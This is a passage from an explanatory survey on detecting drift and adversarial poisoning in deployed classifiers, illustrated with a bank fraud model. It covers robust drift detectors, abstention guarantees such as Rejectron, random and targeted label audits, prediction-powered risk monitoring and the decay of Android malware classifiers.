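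### Poisoning by single items and by whole concepts

Predict-Detect assumes that the labels it requests after an alarm are correct. Korycki and Krawczyk's *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* studies what happens when they are wrong, and distinguishes two types of adversarial drift.

In instance-based poisoning, the adversary inserts separate false items, for example with the wrong label or altered features. Korycki and Krawczyk expect these to slow or distort the model's response to a genuine change rather than cause a false alarm. Outlier filters may catch them when there are few.

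In concept-based poisoning, the false items form a coherent pattern, as a genuine new kind of payment would. Outlier filters don't help, because each item has plenty of similar neighbours. The false items can set off a drift detector, or they can imitate the old data and hide the fact that it is out of date.

### A detector that discounts suspicious data

Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress its inputs and reconstruct them. One layer of units holds the features of an item, another holds its label, and a hidden layer connects the two. If new items follow the patterns the network has learned, it reconstructs them well. The reconstruction error of an item is

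R = √(Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σₖ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²),

where x stands for the features, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the marks above the letters denote reconstructed values. The detector then works in four steps:

1. Average R over a small batch of 25 to 100 items.
2. Fit a straight line to the averages of recent batches to find the trend.
3. Use a Granger causality test to check whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one.
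4. Signal drift if it does not, and otherwise continue.

A standard Granger test limits how often it finds a predictive link that doesn't exist. In the third step, such an error would hide a drift, so the test's significance level limits missed drifts but not false alarms.

The network keeps learning from the stream, which gives an adversary an opening. Korycki and Krawczyk add two defences. The first changes how the network updates each weight w that connects a feature to a hidden unit:

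w ← w − η(reconstruction term − θ̂ × data term).

Here η is the learning rate, and the two terms measure how strongly the feature and the hidden unit are active together in the reconstructed data and in the actual data. The factor θ̂ is computed from the losses in the batch in a way that gives extreme losses little influence. In the ordinary update, θ̂ is 1. The second defence gives each feature a gate that closes when the feature's value looks corrupted under a model of random noise, so that the network learns nothing from that value.

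### Relative Loss of Robustness

To compare detectors, Korycki and Krawczyk propose a measure called Relative Loss of Robustness (RLR). Write M₀ for the accuracy of the classifier on a clean stream and Mₗ for its accuracy at poisoning level l. Then

RLRₗ = (M₀ − Mₗ)/M₀.

If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, RLR is 0.2. A detector that loses no accuracy scores 0, so lower is better. The overall score is the weighted sum of the RLR values at each level, divided by the number of levels.

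The experiments used 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million items each. Instance-based poisoning gave 5% to 25% of the items a randomly chosen wrong label, and concept-based poisoning inserted 10 to 100 small artificial concepts of 250 items each. The robust detector ranked first of six on every stream under both types of poisoning. The other five detectors all track the classifier's errors.

However, the published scores are hard to interpret. The tables treat higher values as better, but the formula implies the opposite. The formula also can't produce an overall score above 0.2, because its weights add up to 1 and it then divides by the number of levels, which is five. Yet on one artificial stream, for example, the robust detector scores 0.85 and its rivals score between 0.55 and 0.67.

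The scores in the tables are probably not the share of accuracy that each system kept. Under concept-based poisoning, one rival scores 0.17 on a protein-structure stream with only two classes. If it had kept 17% of its accuracy, it would have been right less than 17% of the time, and reversing its answers would have made it more than 83% accurate. Such a collapse is implausible because the false concepts made up at most 0.26% of that stream. The rankings may still be sound, since Korycki and Krawczyk also report that accuracy held up better with their detector, but the scores don't show how much better.

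The table compares four versions of the detector by rank, where 1 is the best possible and 4 the worst. The ranks suggest what each defence contributes.

| Version | Average rank, single false items | Average rank, false concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Robust updates only | 2.05 | 2.90 |
| Gates only | 2.95 | 2.10 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Robust updates help more than gates against scattered false items, but less against false concepts. Korycki and Krawczyk explain that the updates discount individual items far from the core of their class, while the noise model used by the gates can represent a whole false distribution.

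None of the simulated attackers responded to these defences. The instance-based attack gives random wrong labels to random items, which is ordinary label noise, but Korycki and Krawczyk stress that adversarial drift differs from noise because someone designs it to do damage while avoiding detection. An adversary who knew about the gates could choose false values that look less like noise. Korycki and Krawczyk also judge the detectors by the accuracy of a classifier that retrains after alarms, so they report no false alarm rates or detection delays.

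### How far the robust detector needs labels

This detector uses the correct label in its reconstruction error, and its robust update depends on the loss between true and predicted labels, so it is not unsupervised by the definition used here. Korycki and Krawczyk also tested it on streams where only 5% to 30% of the items, chosen at random, had labels. It still ranked first on all 12 streams.

Labelling five per cent of the bank's stream would mean investigating 500 payments a day, of which about five would be frauds. The bank would need the labels promptly, and they would have to be hard to falsify, or the adversary could poison them too.

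An operator could drop the label term and monitor only how well the network reconstructs the features, but the detector would then be another comparison of old and new inputs. Monitoring reconstruction error can also miss even large changes if the remaining inputs look familiar, as happened with ABCD(X).

### Abstaining on suspicious inputs

The evidence for both designs so far comes from experiments with particular simulated adversaries. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) instead proves a guarantee against any adversary, even one who knows the model, the algorithm and all the training data. The guarantee requires letting the model abstain on some inputs, which the operator must then handle another way, such as by manual review.

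Earlier work on adversarial inputs mostly considered changes too small for a person to notice. Goldwasser and colleagues allow the adversary to submit any input. They cite a study of explicit images in online advertising, where adversaries made obvious changes, such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a model h trained on n labelled old inputs. It also needs a batch of n new inputs without labels, and it uses a class C of possible models:

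1. Look for a model c in C that agrees with h on all the old inputs and disagrees with it on as many of the new ones as possible.
2. If c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new batch, abstain on every input where the two disagree, and go back to step 1 with the inputs that remain.
3. Otherwise stop, and let h classify the rest.

Rejectron, like Detectron described earlier, trains models to contradict the deployed one. It uses their disagreement to decide which individual inputs the deployed model can't be trusted with, whereas Detectron uses it to raise an alarm. Each round of Rejectron removes more than a share ε of the batch, so with ε = 1% there are fewer than 100 rounds.

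Few errors remain if the true labelling rule f belongs to C and h makes no errors on the old inputs. In that case, f agrees with h on all the old inputs, so the algorithm could choose f in step 1. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the new batch, f would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

The algorithm also abstains on few ordinary inputs. Every model it uses agrees with h on all the old inputs, so it never abstains on them. Ordinary new inputs come from the same distribution, so if the models in C are not too complex, the algorithm will rarely abstain on those either.

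### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem imagines that n ordinary inputs arrive and an adversary then replaces any number of them with anything at all. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the adversary does,

errors on the new batch ≤ ε* and abstentions on the ordinary inputs ≤ ε*,

where

ε* = √((2v/n) log₂(2n)) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

Both quantities are shares of n, and errors count only where the model doesn't abstain. The number v is the VC dimension of C, which measures how complex its models are. It is the largest number of points that models in C can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with nine features, v is 10.

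The guarantee doesn't limit abstentions on the inputs that the adversary replaced. It couldn't do so, because if all the new inputs are unlike anything in the old data, the model should abstain on all of them. For inputs drawn from a fixed new distribution Q, Goldwasser and colleagues show that

abstentions on Q ≤ abstentions on the old distribution P + TV(P, Q),

so a large amount of abstention requires either a large change in the inputs or a model that already abstained often.

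For v = 10, δ = 0.05 and one day of payments, ε* is about 17%. With a year of old payments and a year of new ones, it is about 1.1%, or 110 errors a day, which is still more than the 60 extra frauds. An operator can lower one limit by raising the other. With the same two years of data, limiting errors to 0.3% raises the bound on abstentions to about 4.2% of ordinary payments, or 420 a day.

These are worst-case limits, and the algorithm may do much better in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can improve much on the rate in general, because for some classes of models the sum of errors and abstentions is at least a constant times √(v/n). Cutting error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as much data, compared with about ten times as much when the distribution doesn't change. Against the strongest adversary, n in this bound is the number of old inputs or new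 inputs, whichever is smaller, so a large archive can't make up for a short window of new data.

### Why the new inputs have to be judged together

Suppose a fraudster finds one payment that the model wrongly passes and repeats it many times. A method that examines each payment separately will treat every copy as it treated the first. To detect that an unusual number of payments are alike, a method has to examine the whole batch.

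Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on images of eight handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each letter, made 3,000 almost identical copies of it, and mixed these with ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a neural network that decides whether to abstain on each image without using the rest of the batch, had an error rate of 77% on the adversarial data. When the new images were capital letters, its error rate was 0.8%, because each capital looks unfamiliar even on its own.

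Goldwasser and colleagues tested a very simple version of their own method, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and abstains on inputs that are recognisably new. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rarely abstained on ordinary letters in both tests. The results support examining a whole batch, but the researchers didn't run the iterative algorithm that the theorem covers. Half of each test set was abnormal, so the results provide little evidence about how the method would handle an attack on 0.6% of a stream.

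Abstention is useful even where robust classification is not achievable. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that its algorithms are not robust to small changes to an input, but that they may abstain on changed inputs instead of misclassifying them. Abstaining creates work for a bank's investigators, though. An adversary who wants to exhaust them could send many strange payments, and the theorem would not limit how many of those the model passes to them.

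### Certifying a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, make one decision for the entire new dataset. Their learner receives labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones, and either rejects the new data or accepts them and supplies a classifier. It must meet two conditions:

- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the new distribution.
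- Completeness: if the new inputs follow the same distribution as the old ones, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Most of the guarantees described earlier limit false alarms but not misses. Soundness limits misses by requiring that the learner rarely accept data on which its classifier does badly. Completeness limits false alarms only when the inputs haven't changed at all, so the learner may reject December's payments even if its classifier would handle them well.

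Such a learner can compare moments, which are averages of products of features. In the earlier example, payments were small by day and large at night before the change, and the reverse afterwards. If we code small and day as −1, and large and night as +1, the average of each feature is 0 before and after the change, but the average of their product goes from +1 to −1. A learner that checks products of two features would therefore reject the new data.

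In general, the learner checks the average of each product of up to k features and rejects if any average differs too much from its normal value. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the old labelled data and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign. Matching these averages is enough because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same on the old and new data. The method works for any labelling rule that fits closely between two polynomials of low degree, one never above it and one never below.

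The next table gives some of the running times Klivans and colleagues prove, where d is the number of features. A halfspace is the set of inputs on one side of a flat boundary, as in a linear classifier.

| Labelling rule | Old inputs follow | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace with its boundary through the centre, some errors allowed | Any log-concave distribution with standardised features | Polynomial in d/ε |
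| Any halfspace, no errors | Bell curve | d to the power O(log(1/ε)) |
| Any halfspace, some errors allowed | Bell curve, or uniform on ±1 features | d to the power Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision tree with s nodes, some errors allowed | Uniform on ±1 features | d to the power O(log(s/ε)) |

The symbol O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic ones. Ignoring these factors, for 30 features and ε = 1%, the second row gives about six million steps, while the third gives 30 to the power 10,000, a number with almost 15,000 digits. Allowing the rule to make some errors can make a practical calculation impossible, at least with this method.

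Some classes are hard for every method. One example is monotone functions of ±1 features, where raising a feature can never change the answer from 1 to 0. Known algorithms can learn them from ordinary data in time that grows roughly as 2^√d, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner that meets both conditions above needs time that grows as 2^(cd), where c is a positive constant. They prove the same for convex sets.

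Their work is related to abstention, because any learner with the guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues for a fixed new distribution can also certify a batch, for example by rejecting it whenever the learner would abstain on too many of the new inputs. Certifying a batch directly avoids the need for a routine that finds the best model in C for any data. Abstention guarantees rely on such a routine, and no fast one is known for many classes.

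A bank couldn't apply the results in the table directly, because payment amounts, shops and devices don't follow a normal or uniform distribution. A certificate for total error would also mean little when fraud is rare.

### Both guarantees need a fixed labelling rule

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true rule f is the same for old and new inputs, as do Klivans and colleagues in the version where some model in the class fits both perfectly. Without this assumption, the two supermarket worlds would make both guarantees impossible. The two worlds have identical inputs, so completeness requires the learner to accept them with probability at least 1 − δ, even in the world with 60 extra frauds. Rejectron would abstain on hardly any of these inputs.

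Both papers also consider rules that fit imperfectly, but their guarantees are then weaker. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best model has an error rate of η on both the old and the new data, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions both stay below √(η/8). At the fraud model's usual error rate of 0.7%, this limit is about 3%, or 300 payments a day, five times the size of the attack.

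Klivans and colleagues guarantee an error rate of at most a constant times λ, plus ε, where λ is the lowest combined error in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. They prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. An adversary who changes the labels of familiar inputs raises λ without changing anything the learner tests. A batch can therefore pass the test even when the guaranteed limit on the error rate is much higher than before.

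Goldwasser and colleagues say that a fixed rule is realistic in several applications (but not all), and give illegal images as an example. Under US law, whether an image is illegal depends only on the image itself, so a change of sender or style can't change its label, though a change in the law could.

Payments don't satisfy this assumption. A $40 supermarket purchase at 7 p.m. is honest if the cardholder made it and fraudulent if a thief did, but the bank's record may be the same in both cases. The assumption fails exactly when fraudsters successfully imitate honest customers. It is more plausible for a new kind of fraud that resembles nothing in the old data, and abstention can help there.

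Malware comes closer to the image example. Two identical files contain the same program, so in most cases both are malicious or neither is. (A program for controlling a computer remotely may be an exception, because either a technician or a thief can use it.) But a classifier usually receives only a summary of the file, such as the permissions an app requests or the functions it calls. Malware writers can make a malicious program match the summary of a harmless one, which changes the rule linking summaries to labels even though the rule for complete files stays the same.

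A richer record can therefore bring a real system closer to what the theorems assume. The bank might record how the customer types or holds the phone, which a thief would find harder to copy than the amount spent or the shop. But each feature added to C tends to raise v, which increases the amount of data the abstention guarantee requires.

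## How far do a few true labels close the gap?

The bank can tell the two supermarket worlds apart without any new feature if it learns the correct labels of some payments. The impossibility result covers detectors whose record contains only inputs and outputs, because that record has the same distribution in both worlds. But of the 9,870 payments that the model passes each day, 20 are fraudulent in the healthy world (0.20%) and 80 in the degraded one (0.81%). A labelled sample of passed payments will contain about four times as many frauds, on average, in the degraded world.

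The sample has to be random. If every passed payment has the same chance of selection, whatever its label, the share of fraud in the sample will on average equal the share in the stream. This holds however the inputs or the labelling rule have changed, even if someone changed them on purpose. Instead of making assumptions about how the data change, the operator only has to assume that the sampling, which they control, works as intended.

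### A random audit of the fraud model

Suppose investigators already check every flagged payment, so the audit only has to cover the passed ones. The bank picks 680 of them at random, and investigators find out which are fraudulent. If a share p of passed payments is fraudulent, the number of frauds K in the sample follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = (680 choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁸⁰⁻ᵏ

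| Frauds in the sample | Healthy world | Degraded world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| 4 or more | 5.1% | 80.1% |

Raising an alarm at four or more frauds gives a false alarm rate of about 5% and a power of about 80%. The total variation distance between the two worlds was zero without labels and is now at least 0.75.

The audit needs fewer labels because it leaves out the flagged payments. If the bank sampled all payments and counted errors of both kinds, the error rate would rise only from 0.7% to 1.3%, and the bank would need about 1,660 labels for the same false alarm rate and power.

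Smaller changes need many more labels. The next table keeps the false alarm rate near 5% and the power near 80%.

| Missed frauds a day (normally 20) | Share of passed payments | Labels needed | Alarm at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.81% | 680 | 4 frauds |
| 60 | 0.61% | 1,300 | 6 |
| 40 | 0.41% | 4,200 | 14 |
| 30 | 0.30% | 14,900 | 40 |

As before, the evidence per item is proportional to the square of the change, so when a small rise is halved, detecting it takes roughly four times as many labels. The number of labels in the last row is larger than the number of payments the model passes in a day, so the bank would have to collect them over several days.

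Even 680 labels a day would take 57 hours of work at five minutes each. The bank could instead audit 68 payments a day and run the test every ten days, which would also cut false alarms from one every 20 days to one every 200 on average. But an attack that began at the start of a ten-day period would add 600 missed frauds before the test. A confidence sequence would let the bank check after every label, though it would need more labels.

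### The adversary must not foresee the draw

If the bank audits only morning payments and fraudsters find out, they can make their 60 extra payments in the afternoon, and the audit will find the usual number of frauds. Fraudsters can also influence a sample without predicting it. If investigators replace a selected payment whenever nobody answers the phone, a fraudster can drop out of the sample by supplying a dead number. The bank should select payments only after they arrive, keep the random numbers secret, and record unanswered cases as unresolved instead of replacing them.

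Fraudsters may still learn which earlier payments the bank audited, for example because it called the cardholder. This doesn't bias the estimated share of missed fraud if the bank makes a fresh random draw for each payment, because the next fraud is then as likely to be audited as any other payment.

Whether the adversary can see the sample can matter when the operator uses it to answer many questions. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study an adversary who sees the current sample and chooses each new item accordingly. In one of their examples, a small sample of fixed size represents any stream chosen in advance, but this adversary can make the sample very unrepresentative unless its size grows almost as fast as the stream. A sample of order ln|R|/ε² restores the guarantee, where R is the collection of groups whose shares the sample must reproduce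 to within ε.

The adversary gains almost nothing if the bank checks only one group, such as missed frauds. If the bank searches the sample for fraud in any of a million combinations of shop, hour and amount, ln|R| is about 14, so the required sample is much larger. *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (2023) links the extra sample size to how hard the groups are to learn when an adversary picks the examples one at a time. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) describes the link as an equivalence and notes that the adversary in this model has full access to the sampler's internal state.

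### Labelling only after an alarm

With several detectors, including MD3 and Predict-Detect, the operator requests labels only after an unsupervised alarm. These labels can show that the alarm was false, but if degradation triggers no alarm, the operator requests no labels and can't discover it.

Cao tested monitors on US census data with models trained in California, and limited the share of items each monitor could label under normal conditions. Inputs in Washington, D.C. and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate of a model that predicts income fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore lets input changes trigger labelling but never an alarm.

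When a harmful change also altered the inputs, a monitor that used input changes to decide when to request labels detected it quickly. For a model of travel times, with a label budget of 0.2%, detection took 858 to 1,051 items on average. The best of three rules that used only earlier labels took 18 to 19 times as long. Cao then changed the model's errors without changing the inputs. The input-triggered monitor missed this change in all 500 runs of 200,000 items, while a rule based on earlier labels missed it in two runs. A hybrid that split the budget between the two approaches missed it in 49 runs, and was almost as fast as the input-triggered monitor when the inputs did change.

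The rules based on earlier labels alternate between labelling every item and pausing. They keep labelling while the results look bad and pause once the results look good. This addresses the slow build-up of evidence when sampling at a constant rate. In the earlier CUSUM example, detection took 33,000 payments with every label, but would take about 3.3 million, or 11 months, with a random 1% of the labels.

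Some waiting is unavoidable. Cao proves that if a rule normally labels a share b of items and chooses them from its label history alone, its worst-case delay is at least about

ln A / h + 1/b,

where A sets the control on false alarms and h is the evidence per label, as before. The first term is the time needed to collect evidence, and the second is the wait for the next label when a change begins just after the last one. If the inputs don't change, the same limit applies to every rule, even one that examines the inputs. For the bank, labelling 1% of payments makes the second term only 100 payments.

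Input-triggered labelling has the opposite problem when the inputs change harmlessly, because it collects labels that aren't needed. In Washington, where the income model had improved, Cao's monitor triggered requests for more than 99.7% of all labels. The budget limits labelling only while the inputs look normal. An adversary could probably exploit this by sending strange but harmless inputs until the investigators run out of time.

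### Combining true labels with synthetic ones

Prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM), the method of Zhang and colleagues, tries to get more information from each true label. A second model supplies "synthetic" labels, which are cheap but may be wrong, and a few true labels correct for its mistakes. At each time step, the operator has n items with true labels and N items without. The estimated risk is

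R̂ₜ = η × (average synthetic loss on the N unlabelled items) + (average true loss on the n labelled items) − η × (average synthetic loss on the same n items).

The synthetic loss compares the deployed model's prediction with the synthetic label. The setting η determines how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels. When η = 0, it uses only true labels.

Suppose a second fraud model marks 0.50% of all passed payments as fraudulent. In an audit of 680 of them, investigators find five frauds (0.74%), while the second model marks three payments (0.44%). With η = 1, the estimate is 0.50% + 0.74% − 0.44% = 0.80%. This is slightly higher than the audit's 0.74% because, by chance, the second model marks a smaller share of the audited payments than of the full stream.

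The estimate is unbiased, however poor the synthetic labels are. Labelled and unlabelled items at a given step come from the same distribution, so their synthetic losses have the same expected value. The first and last terms therefore cancel on average, leaving the expected true loss, which is the risk. The operator must choose η using only earlier data, because the two terms might not cancel if η depended on the current losses.

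PPRM averages these estimates over time and applies the running-risk rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas. It computes both the lower confidence sequence and the upper bound on the initial risk from the same kind of estimate. The rule's limit on the lifetime false alarm rate still holds.

Zhang and colleagues call this guarantee assumption-free because it requires no assumptions about the synthetic labels or how the data change. But the true labels must be correct, and the labelled items must be representative of the stream. If investigators choose which payments to label, or fraudsters can avoid having theirs selected, the terms no longer cancel.

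### What PPRM gains over true labels alone

Zhang and colleagues tested PPRM on two main tasks, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled items per step. In the first, the image test described earlier, noise gradually increased and a larger network supplied the synthetic labels. In the second, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, and other language models supplied the labels. The table gives approximate average times.

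| Task | Risk crosses the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with PPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 760 |
| Questions | Step 280 | Step 530 | Step 500 |

PPRM reduced the delay by about 20% on the images and 12% on the questions. It also helped on images when the classifier's own confidence replaced the second network, with an alarm at about step 760 instead of 790. On the question task, a version that adjusts η over time gave an alarm at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and step 450 with the strongest. With η fixed at 1, the alarm with the weakest model came at step 528, almost no better than with true labels alone.

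These gains are modest, and they are not assured, because the guarantee limits only false alarms. By default, the experiments also allowed a 25% lifetime probability of a false alarm. An operator who wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

Synthetic labels speed up detection only if they predict the true losses. If ρ is the correlation between the true and synthetic losses, the best choice of η multiplies the variance of the estimate by

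1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N).

With one true label for every 15 unlabelled items, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by about three quarters, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by less than a quarter. Synthetic labels also widen the possible range of R̂ₜ from between 0 and 1 to between −η and 1 + η, which loosens the confidence sequence. Zhang and colleagues found that a poor labelling model with a fixed η could make PPRM slower than using the true labels alone.

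When frauds exactly imitate honest payments, the second model's predictions help very little. In the supermarket example, even if the model predicted the true share of fraud in both groups of passed payments, 6% in the evening supermarket group and 0.2% in the other, its predictions would explain only about 4% of the variation in the true losses. Nothing in the inputs separates the 60 frauds in the evening group from the 940 honest payments, so the bank would need almost as many labels as in a plain random audit.

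### Aiming labels at suspicious payments

If the bank knew that the new fraud was among evening supermarket payments, it could audit only those. In the healthy world none of them is fraudulent, and in the degraded world 6% are, so labelling 27 of them would reveal at least one fraud with 81% probability. Random sampling needs 680 labels for the same power.

An operator rarely knows which inputs to label, but the model's uncertainty may help them choose. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends requesting labels where predictions are most uncertain, because models often do worst there. An unweighted average of the errors on those inputs would overstate the model's overall error rate, so the operator has to weight them.

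Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, estimate a classifier's error by dividing the items into groups and labelling a number from each group in proportion to its size. Within a group, they select item x with probability q(x), which is higher for items more likely to be misclassified, and multiply its error by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under uniform sampling. The estimate remains unbiased as long as every item has some chance of selection.

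On a proprietary dataset where the classifier was wrong on 0.44% of cases, 500 labels chosen this way gave a mean squared error 6.3 times smaller than 500 random labels did, which is about as precise as using 3,200 random labels. The gain depends on how well the score predicts errors. On a small breast cancer dataset, weighted sampling without groups was slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups made it 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.

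An adversary who knows the targeting rule can cause errors among payments the operator rarely labels. Suppose the bank gives 612 of its 680 labels to the most doubtful tenth of passed payments, where 16 of the 20 missed frauds normally fall. The other 68 labels cover the remaining 8,883 payments. If the 60 extra frauds look doubtful, the audit will find them easily. If they imitate legitimate payments well enough to be passed with high confidence, the 68 labels have only a 39% chance of including any fraud from the 8,883. Each fraud they do include counts as 131, so the estimate for that group is usually either zero or far too high. The estimate is still unbiased, but the manipulation has made it very imprecise.

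The bank can limit this risk by reserving part of the budget for random sampling. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, divide labels between suspicious and neglected regions. Their method, PASS, is designed for models that predict numbers. At each step it does the following:

1. It picks earlier labelled points with probability proportional to their squared errors, and requests labels for new points nearby.
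2. It divides the input space into cells and spends the rest of the budget on randomly proposed cells, accepting a cell more readily the longer it has gone without a label.
3. It tracks the spread of the errors, or the average of the largest ones, and raises an alarm when a moving average of this figure passes a threshold.

In simulations where an abrupt change affected 1% of the input space, PASS with half the labels assigned to neglected regions detected the change 38.6% sooner on average than random sampling. Assigning 20% to those regions usually worked better for weak changes in small regions. In one test with five features, the average detection delay was 39 steps at 20%, 54 at 50% and 65 at 80%.

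Pyeon and colleagues prove that PASS never neglects any cell for ever, but it may still neglect one for a long time. Their eight-feature test had 65,536 cells, so with ten labels a step for neglected regions, one complete pass would take more than 6,500 steps. The simulations also let PASS choose almost any point to label, whereas a bank can only label payments that customers or fraudsters make.

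None of the simulations included an adversary. An adversary who knew the rule could create difficult but harmless cases in one region to attract labels there. If this diverted 80% of the bank's 680 labels and the other 136 were random, an alarm triggered by two missed frauds among those 136 would have a 3% false alarm rate and only 30% power.

*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that industry experts prefer to plan labelling sessions in advance. The paper's system, CDSeer, groups recent inputs into clusters and selects at most about 1% of the inputs for labelling. It spreads those labels to similar inputs, trains an "inspector" model on the labelled inputs, and tracks how often the inspector's predictions differ from the deployed model's. On a proprietary Ericsson dataset, CDSeer's alarms were 57.1% more precise than an earlier method's, and it used 99% fewer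 labels.

The schedule can be public as long as the selected items remain secret. Spreading labels is riskier when fraudsters imitate honest customers. If the evening supermarket payments form one cluster and only one of them is labelled, there is a 94% chance that the label is "honest" and CDSeer spreads it to all 60 frauds.

### While the labels are on their way

An audit can shorten the wait for fraud labels, because an investigator can call the cardholder instead of waiting for a complaint. But an auditor can't find out today whether a borrower will repay a loan next year, so in that case the operator has to rely on indirect signals.

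*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes maturation curves, which estimate the final number of frauds from the reports received so far. On the Ant International timetable, 65.5% of reports usually arrive within 30 days. By then the bank has 52 reports of a bad day's missed frauds, and dividing 52 by 0.655 gives an estimate of about 80 missed frauds in total.

The estimate assumes that reporting habits stay the same. Suppose the fraudsters switch to small payments that cardholders are slow to notice, and cardholders report only 10% of the 60 extra frauds within 30 days. The bank would have about 19 reports and estimate only 29 missed frauds. Complaints and manual review rates can also reveal problems, but they also change with staffing and policy and may lag by weeks.

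PPRM loses its main advantage if labels come only at some time steps. Zhang and colleagues use the label-free bound of Schirmer and colleagues for the steps without labels, so they again rely on its assumption about false selections. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* recommends checking true labels at regular intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence the operator can tolerate.

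### When the labels are wrong

When fraud is rare, a few mistakes by investigators can greatly inflate the apparent rate of missed fraud. Suppose they wrongly label 0.5% of honest payments as fraudulent. The apparent rate in the healthy world rises from 0.2% to 0.7%, which raises the false alarm rate of the 680-label audit from 5% to about 70%. If the bank knows the investigators' error rate, it can raise the threshold, but it would need about 1,660 labels to restore the original false alarm rate and power.

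The opposite mistake, missing frauds, is less damaging if it is consistent. If investigators recognise only half of all frauds, before and after the attack, the rates halve and the bank needs twice as many labels. The problem is worse if they miss the new frauds in particular. This might happen if they judge payments from the same record that the model uses, because the imitations look honest in that record.

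The labels should therefore come from a source that the adversary doesn't control. A call to the cardholder can expose a fraudulent purchase that looks exactly like a genuine one, unless the thief has also taken over the phone number. Automatic substitutes for labels are easier to manipulate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that if an operator treats anomaly scores as approximate labels, attackers will aim for low scores.

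Random selection also makes it harder to cause a false alarm by poisoning the labels. The bank audits about one passed payment in 15, so most false disputes never enter the sample. Raising the average count from its normal 1.4 to the alarm level of four would take about 38 false disputes a day, even if the investigators believed every one. If the bank counted all disputes, every false one would add to the total.

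## What do real streams with real adversaries show?

Researchers chose how the adversaries behaved in the simulations described so far, including the phishing attacks. Real malware authors have spent years changing their programs to get past security checks. Archives keep dated copies of these programs, so a researcher can train a classifier on early files, run it on later ones in order, and score it with labels collected afterwards.

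### Testing in time order

Many published tests of malware classifiers mixed old and new files at random, which made the classifiers look better than they were. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. It tested Drebin, a linear model based on features such as the permissions an app requests, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. With a random split, their F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.84. When the models were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36.

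Random splits inflate the score because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random training set usually contains a program from the same family as each program in the test set, but a deployed model has to classify programs from families that did not exist when it was trained.

The share of malware in the test data also affects the score. Kan and colleagues trained one version of Drebin mostly on malware and tested it in time order. Its F1 was 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.80 when 90% were. The model was the same in both tests, but it raised fewer false alarms in the second because there were fewer benign apps.

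### How fast accuracy falls

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended such tests to just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four classifiers on the apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The figures for later periods are averages over the years in each period.

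| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Almost all of the classifier's loss in accuracy came from missing more malware, and it flagged fewer benign apps than before. If half of the apps were malware throughout, it would flag about 50% of all apps at first and about 19% later. An operator without labels would notice that fall but could easily mistake it for a drop in malware. The label shift correction described earlier would estimate that malware had fallen from 50% of the stream to about 17%.

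F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. The last drop is hard to interpret because the number of malware samples also fell, from 7,892 to 794. If each year had 50,000 benign apps and the classifier kept missing 64.1% of malware and flagging 1.3% of benign apps, F1 would still fall from about 0.50 to 0.33. The share of malware missed does not depend on the ratio of malware to benign apps, but it is noisy when samples are scarce, and the collection has only 23 malware samples from 2025.

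### Does the decay show in the inputs?

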